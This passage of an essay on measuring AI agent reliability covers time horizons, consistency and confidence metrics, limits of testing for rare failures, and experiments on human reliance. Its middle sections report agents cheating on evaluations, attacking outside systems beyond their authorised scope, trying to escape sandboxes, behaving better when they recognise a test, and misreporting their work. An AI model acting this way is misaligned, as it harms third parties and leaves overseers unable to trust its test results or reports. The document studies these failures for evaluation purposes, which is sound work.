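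Users can learn which tasks to give A, whereas B might fail at any task. But B is better when results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, because users can keep trying until it succeeds. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested models on programming tasks and found that the average pass rate overstated the share of tasks users could count on without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for models of middling ability, since models that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail have less room to vary.

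Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To reach 90%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps, but fixes 90% of its errors before they do damage, has an effective error rate of 0.1% and completes about 90% of such tasks. The calculation is also too pessimistic if errors cluster in a few difficult tasks. Testers therefore cannot work out the success rate from single steps and need to run agents on whole tasks.

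### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports agents' success on whole tasks as a time horizon. It times human experts on a set of tasks, runs each model on them, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed with a given probability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time humans take. A two-hour horizon means that the model can do tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours.

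*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure.

Few people would leave a task to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. These are always shorter, by an amount that depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. At 30 minutes its odds are four to one, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so anyone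 who needs that level of reliability should test for it directly.

Time horizons also depend on the tasks used to measure them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

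In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam says he thinks such tests make AI look better at ordinary work than it is. Using data OpenAI released about its staff's use of AI, he argues that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and real work is often messier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from her organisation, Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of general capability. Neither result contradicts METR's measurements, but both are reasons not to assume that a horizon for software tasks applies to an office job.

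### Four dimensions of agent reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge a system by more than its average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tests them on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. It also uses 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

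| Dimension | What they tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task gave the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low for results, with little improvement in newer models |
| Robustness | Whether agents coped with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High for faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many models |
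| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence, given after the task, matched its success and separated successes from failures | Better calibration in newer models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations in newer models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. That score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

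The team publishes its results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which scores the consistency of results on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The 15 agents average between 0.55 and 0.87. Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, because the least accurate agent, which succeeds only 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80, while one that succeeds 71.1% of the time scores 0.71. With only five runs, chance also affects the score, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

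The confidence figures are the most relevant to a user deciding when to check an agent's work. The most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.54, so it barely separates successes from failures. A company using this agent could not save much work by checking only its low-confidence results. The best AUROC of any agent is 0.75.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy should be treated with some caution, because the two scores use different scales. Most agents were already close to the maximum on robustness, which left the overall reliability score little room to rise. The six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the six highest reliability scores. Still, low consistency and weak discrimination are problems regardless of how accuracy changed. Scores also vary between kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on one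 benchmark and 0.61 on the other, according to its *Agent* page from Princeton.

Rabanser and colleagues note that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. Benchmark answers can also be wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the other 26. An agent that confidently solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Most agents appeared better calibrated without the faulty tasks.

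### How much testing rare failures require

A system can pass every trial in a test and still fail later. If it errs at rate *e* and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is about 5%. So 300 trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

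Testing for rare, serious failures can require an impractical number of trials. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without such a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion error-free hours to show. Engineers in these industries therefore do not rely only on counting failures. Nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, but nobody has a comparably complete account of how a large language model could fail.

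Repeating a task gives less evidence about how an agent will perform on other tasks than testing a new one does. Suppose an agent ran each of the 26 airline tasks five times and never made a serious mistake. Even after those 130 runs, it might still make serious mistakes on up to 11% of tasks of that kind, because the test sampled only 26 of them. Such limits are also valid only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle in use. If the developer changes the model, or customers start asking for different things, the old results may no longer apply.

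### Computational reliabilism

These tests examine what a system does without examining how it works. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism. Like Goldman, they hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. They reject the view of some philosophers that people can be justified in believing a system's results only if they understand how it produced them. On Durán and Formanek's account, a pathologist could be justified in accepting a program's classification of a tissue sample without knowing how the program reached it.

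She would still need the kinds of evidence that Durán and Pozzi list. Tests that repeat runs and alter inputs provide evidence about the program's technical robustness. She might also learn that the developers had validated the program by the usual methods in her field, and that independent laboratories had examined it and accepted its results.

Those who favour transparency can object that a good record does not show why a system succeeds. A program might recognise cancer by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on images of its sickest patients. It would do well on that hospital's images and fail elsewhere, and someone who could see how it worked might notice this before any patient was harmed. A reliabilist can answthat testing the program at a second hospital would also reveal the problem. But testers have to think of doing that, and knowing how a program works may help them decide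 what to test. Transparency can therefore add to the evidence that a system is reliable, even if it is not required for relying on one.

A second objection applies to reliabilism in general. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once, that these types may differ in reliability, and that reliabilists have no principled way to choose between them. This is a practical problem for AI. A chatbot that answers a question about a child's drug dose is answering a question, a medical question, and a question about children's doses in a particular wording. It may be reliable at the first and unreliable at the last. For someone about to give the dose, the chatbot's reliability on the narrowest type with enough test cases is usually the best guide, but narrower types have fewer cases, which makes the estimate of reliability less certain.

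It also matters who has the evidence that a system is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it, and denied that the man's clairvoyant beliefs are justified. A doctor who knows a program's test results has evidence of how reliable it is, but her patient may have none. The patient can rely on the doctor if she has examined the results, but someone who consults a chatbot at home usually has nobody to do this for them.

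Computational reliabilists also count acceptance by scientists as evidence, but its value depends on how well those scientists have checked. Researchers were already using the benchmark τ-bench when others found that nearly half of its airline tasks contained errors. Acceptance strengthens the case for relying on a system when independent groups have looked for its faults, but adds little when they have only repeated the developer's figures.

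## Tests of how AI agents behave when they act alone

Benchmarks mostly record whether an agent finished a task. An agent that chooses its own means may finish it in a way its user would never have allowed, or claim to have finished when it has not. For example, a bookkeeper might give an agent access to her firm's email and accounts and ask it to reconcile the accounts every evening. If a bank statement were missing after 200 correct reconciliations, one agent would tell her, while another would invent a figure that made the books balance, or find a colleague's password in the email and log in to the bank. The two agents could have identical records until then because nothing had gone wrong on the earlier evenings.

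The bookkeeper wants her agent to be like the partner in Dorsch and Deroy's example, who has never cut hair but reliably takes care over unfamiliar tasks. On one view, honesty and staying within what the user has authorised are just further kinds of reliability, so testers can count false reports and unauthorised acts as they count wrong answers. On another view, counting is not enough, because agents get into situations that no tester foresaw. To predict what an agent will do there, people need to judge what it gives weight to, such as whether it avoids other people's bank accounts or has merely had no use for them so far. That judgement would be a thin form of moral appraisal, which calls an agent honest or reckless without holding that it deserves praise or blame.

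### Cheating on tests of ability

Testers must decide how to treat cheating before they can measure what some agents can do. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

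| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20, its success rate is 60% if testers count cheating as failure, 75% if they discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if they count cheating as success. Discarding those attempts assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

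METR's usual rule gives the most relevant figure for someone deciding whether to hand over work, since a result obtained by forbidden means is not what the user asked for. But that figure still counts undetected cheating as success. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the test set-up, including the prompts and the wording of instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

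### Acting outside the authorised scope

AISI has also tested whether agents attack outsiders. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise with the safeguards that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

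Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A conscientious colleague would also ask, but would not take that reply as permission to attack strangers. Counting only permission requests would have made Astra look the safest of the three.

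In an earlier exercise, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. OpenAI notes that they did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, and AISI regards this omission as a possible cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had provided internet access and turned off the safeguards.

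Vague instructions explain only part of this. A locksmith hired to test a company's doors knows not to break into the building opposite, even if nobody said so. No list of prohibitions could be complete, so anyone who delegates open-ended work relies on the other party to infer the rest sensibly. An agent that stays within limits only when someone spells them out is reliable for a narrower range of work than most users would assume.

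OpenAI's own tests favoured Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office settings. These results are compatible with AISI's because they come from different situations, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in another.

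### Whether conduct carries over

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of a simulation. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

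Its researchers then went back to points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Both models had committed the same kind of violation, but clearer authorisation would probably help much more with Opus 4.7 than clearer signs that the systems are real would with Mythos 5. This is the best evidence that counting violations is not enough, because a count would not have revealed the difference.

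A single judgment of a model's character would also be misleading. Anthropic tested eight models in simulations based on the incidents. In one, an agent could complete a hacking exercise only by acting outside its scope, and researchers recorded severely harmful acts such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, the agent had to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to complete ordinary software tasks.

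| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises but never tried to leave its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 did less harm in those exercises but was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, and that the exact ranking of models depends on how that tester works. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The sandbox results give some reason to doubt this, because those tasks involved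 no hacking.

Some tendencies do spread from one setting to another. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. It then ran a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight models in the table never did. So learning to exploit a scoring system can make a model more willing to attack outsiders. This gives testers reason to worry about a model that cheats on coding tests, even if it has never harmed anyone.

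### When a model recognises a test

Test results are a guide to a model's future conduct only if it would behave similarly outside the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason from written principles against such behaviour, and its rate of covert action across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

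The effect can be written down. Let *b*₁ be the rate of misconduct when a model treats its situation as a test, and *b*₀ the rate when it treats it as real. If it treats a share *r* of situations as tests, then

rate of misconduct = *r b*₁ + (1 − *r*) *b*₀.

An AI model that recognises some tests can misbehave less often in testing than in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers would see it misbehave 2.8% of the time, but users would see 10% if it never mistook real work for a test. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise. For the same reason, the rule that *n* trials without an error put the error rate below about 3/*n* fails for ordinary use.

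Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. Suppose such a model did harm in 40% of the situations it believed were simulated and in no others. If it recognized 80% of tests, testers would observe harm in 32% of them. If it mistook real work for a simulation 5% of the time, it would do harm in 2% of real work. That rate is far lower, but still alarming if the harm is an attack on a real company, so the model's safety depends partly on how well it can tell a simulation from reality.

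Researchers can't estimate *b*₀ just from the runs in which a model does not mention a test. The model may recognise a test without saying so, or state a belief that does not affect its behaviour. Changing one piece of evidence and observing what else changes, as Anthropic did, is more informative than the model's own account. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its results on GPT-6 Astra, and said only that it was possible the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

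Better conduct in tests is therefore ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record is strong evidence that a model doesn't misbehave openly, but it hardly helps rule out misbehaviour when nobody is looking, because a model that misbehaved only then would also have a clean record. But if neither many faults nor few can reassure anyone, behavioural tests alone can't settle the question. METR says that answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing whether training may have suppressed evidence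 of something worse.

A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, OpenAI conceded that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that its audits before release found no sign of conduct as bad as that of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

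### Scope, honesty and persistence

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within scope and on how it told users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but would sometimes use outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

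Part of the difficulty is weighing the cost of asking against the harm that not asking might cause. Suppose asking the bookkeeper takes £5 of her time, and going ahead without asking has a 1% chance of exceeding her authority. The agent should ask if the resulting harm would cost more than £500. But the harm may fall on someone else, such as the colleague whose password the agent uses, and an agent trained only to satisfy its user would ignore that person's loss. How much to count such losses is a moral judgment, which developers make, deliberately or not, when they choose which behaviour to reward.

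Honest reporting affects reliability more directly. A user who can't watch an agent work usually checks it by reading its account of what it did. The bookkeeper might catch 90% of errors when the account is accurate and none when it is false. If the agent gives a false account of a fifth of its errors, she catches only 72% of all errors. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes but always reports them could be safer to rely on, even though its success rate would be lower.

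Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problems and reward the correct behaviour in further training. This might produce a model that always stays in scope, or one that stays in scope only where the training could detect a violation. The same tests might not distinguish the two models.

AI models have continued to become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model was told to break in, so the test measured what it could do if it went beyond its assigned task, not how often it would do so.

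### What developers say they are aiming for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should behave, with different emphases. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 focuses on character. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation and partly because training a model to follow a narrow rule mechanically may affect its behavior in unrelated areas. It also aims for an AI that people can rightly trust given the evidence they have. But it says Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing.

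OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, mainly describes expected behaviour. It sets out whose instructions take precedence when they conflict, and later versions tell agents to act within an agreed scope and limit side effects. Bookkeepers and testers can check conduct against such a standard more easily than they can judge whether a model has good values. But the Model Spec also relies on judgment, since no specification could list every side effect.

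Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Models from both companies have acted far outside their scope, and the models differ in too many other ways for the incidents to show which approach works better. In a test it had kept out of the training, Anthropic did find that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This modestly supports the hope that good conduct learned in some situations will carry over to others.

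### Prediction without moral agency

A sceptic about trustworthy AI can accept all these findings and still deny that they require the machine to be a moral agent. Calling Mythos 5 reckless summarises how it acted and predicts that it will take similar risks again. Engineers call glass brittle for similar reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, without deciding whether it wants anything. Recognising a test doesn't require a mind either. Nobody blamed the software when American regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a program that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them.

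This answer seems right about what people need from the agent. If the bookkeeper knew that the agent would tell her about a missing statement in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, its motives would not matter to her. Words such as "honest" and "reckless" still help testers choose which untested situations to try next. For example, an agent that invents a figure in one test might also invent a source in another.

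The sceptic can't yet supply the 9,999. AISI draws on past incidents to design new tests, and it says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. Until testers can find such failures, the bookkeeper can at least reduce how much depends on the agent's conduct. If she gives it a read-only copy of the accounts and no access to the email, it can't use a colleague's password, and she only needs to check whether its figures and report are true.

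## Experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately

A bookkeeper whose agent reports honestly on its own work still has to decide which of its figures to check. Dorsch and Deroy hold that someone in her position needs only a reliable system and information about how reliable it is. Their claim is partly a prediction that people who see this information will follow the system more when it is more reliable, and so make better decisions. Researchers have generally found that people respond to such information, but there is much less evidence that it improves their decisions.

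### Confidence scores

Dorsch and Deroy cite two experiments in support of their proposal. They say that *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that reliability scores made joint decisions more accurate and helped people calibrate their reliance. The paper reports better-calibrated reliance but found no improvement in accuracy.

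Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants guessed whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged another 40, earning 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. They first answered alone, then chose between their own answer and a program's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

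Participants who saw no confidence scores followed the program about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw the scores followed it much more often than the others did when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Participants working alone got 65% of cases right, and the program got 75%.

The likely reason is that the participants and the program were both less accurate on the same cases. Participants were less accurate than the program at every level of its confidence, even when it was unsure. Suppose a program gets 90% of 50 easy cases and 60% of 50 hard ones right, while a person gets 80% and 55%. If she follows the program on the easy cases and trusts herself on the hard ones, she can expect 72.5 right answers. If she always follows it, she can expect 75. Confidence scores improve her decisions only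 if they help her identify cases where she would do better than the program.

Zhang and colleagues think the scores might help experts who know things the program does not. They tried to imitate this by telling some participants that the program ignored marital status, but those participants followed it about as often as the others. The experiment was also small and could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that scores improve decisions.

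The other experiment, in Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), was much larger. In it, 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. All the participants saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether showing scores is better than showing none. It compared programs whose scores were all between 50% and 80% with programs whose scores were all above 80%. It also varied the accuracy the researchers claimed for the program and the program's actual accuracy on the first 20 cases, which participants learned before judging 20 more.

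The table gives the effects on those later cases, measured in standard deviations.

| What differed | Belief that the program's answers were right | Switching to the program's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Claimed accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, but uncertain |
| Record of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

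High confidence scores made people think the program was more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow it. Rechkemmer and Yin found that in the first 20 cases, among participants whose program was right 55% of the time, these scores explained about 11% of the variation in belief that the program was right, but only 0.5% of the variation in switching to its answer.

In this experiment, scores increased belief even when they did not match the program's performance, so they misled anyone who believed them. Participants rated the answers of the 55% program 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right when its confidence scores were at least 80% than when they were lower. Dorsch and Deroy nevertheless read the experiment as showing that scores increase belief as long as they match the program's performance. The experiment is also a weak test of the proposal to show call screeners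 a score for each family, because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones.

In the last 20 cases every program gave the same answers, of which 16 were right, but participants still followed a program with a good record much more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that this was irrational because 20 cases is a small sample. That seems harsh, because a program that is right 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, so participants had good reason to doubt a program with a record of 11. The record misled them because the researchers had chosen the cases to produce it.

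Other results are more favourable to accurate confidence scores. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports that 130 people who monitored an image-sorting program did better when its confidence was calibrated than when it was always high. This shows that accurate scores can be better than misleading ones, but not that they are better than no scores. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found in one experiment that overstating a system's confidence improved people's accuracy. Exaggeration can help people who follow a good system too rarely, but it misleads them about when to follow it. Better decisions in one experiment therefore do not prove that a system has communicated its reliability well.

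Understanding a system's accuracy may not be enough for people to rely on it appropriately either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain accuracy figures. The analogies could make the figures easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

### The wording and length of answers

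Chatbots usually give no confidence score, so people judge their reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to read models' answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. They call the difference between the two the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

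Steyvers and colleagues found that participants overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, participants judged the models' accuracy better. Chatbots' explanations could therefore give users more information about reliability than they usually do. But the participants only judged the answers and did not have to act on them. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, what people believed about an answer often made little difference to whether they followed it.

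In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to AI answers that include expressions of doubt. They gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance, so small differences in wording may matter.

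### Explanations and prompts to think first

Explanations should help people judge when to rely on a system if they reveal when its reasoning is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, where a chart showed how much each fact contributed to the program's prediction. Participants followed the program about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the charts, so this result alone is weak evidence.

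Larger experiments suggest that explanations often persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim's team found that explanations from a language model made participants more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Participants accepted fewer incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The same year, Gaole He and colleagues let people question a system about its advice on loan applications. These people still relied on the system too much, and using a language model to make the conversation more fluent increased their overreliance.

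When an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, explanations can improve their results just by making them follow the system more often, even if the explanations don't help them tell right advice from wrong. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the program was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. The explanations there made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice.

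Explanations can help when they make the AI's advice easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI system. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to check or when a right answer paid more. This fits the rule that a check is worth making when it takes less effort than the harm it prevents would justify.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called such measures cognitive forcing. They had people either answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when they simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures that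 improved reliance.

That favourable rating needs qualifying, because the review's own tables show that Buçinca's and Vasconcelos's teams measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. A prompt that makes people more sceptical overall will reduce over-reliance even if it also makes them reject good advice. Suppose people initially disagree with a system in 100 cases, and it is right in 60 of them. Without a prompt, they make 45 mistakes by rejecting 15 right answers and accepting 30 wrong ones. With a prompt, they accept only 20 wrong answers, a third fewer, but they still make 44 mistakes because they now reject 24 right ones.

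In 2024, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tested showing people a second opinion alongside the AI's advice. People who always saw one over-relied on the AI less often, but rejected good advice more often. Letting people choose whether to ask for a second opinion sometimes reduced over-reliance without making them reject more good advice.

### How people with AI compare with either alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve on the better one's result when that was the person, and to worsen it when that was the AI.

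The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text, but only about a tenth of the results came from these. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. The experiments varied widely and mostly used older systems, so the average does not predict how well a particular person and system would do together.

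Studies of more capable models suggest that people can fail to benefit even from very good advice. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap among the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual sources. Some users left out important details, and others did not follow a correct suggestion.

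These experiments used models that are now well out of date. Today's models may ask better questions or present their answers more clearly, but only trials with users could show that. A model's score alone is a poor guide to how much a patient should rely on its answers, because the model may have been tested on more complete descriptions of symptoms than she gives it.

### Professionals given wrong advice

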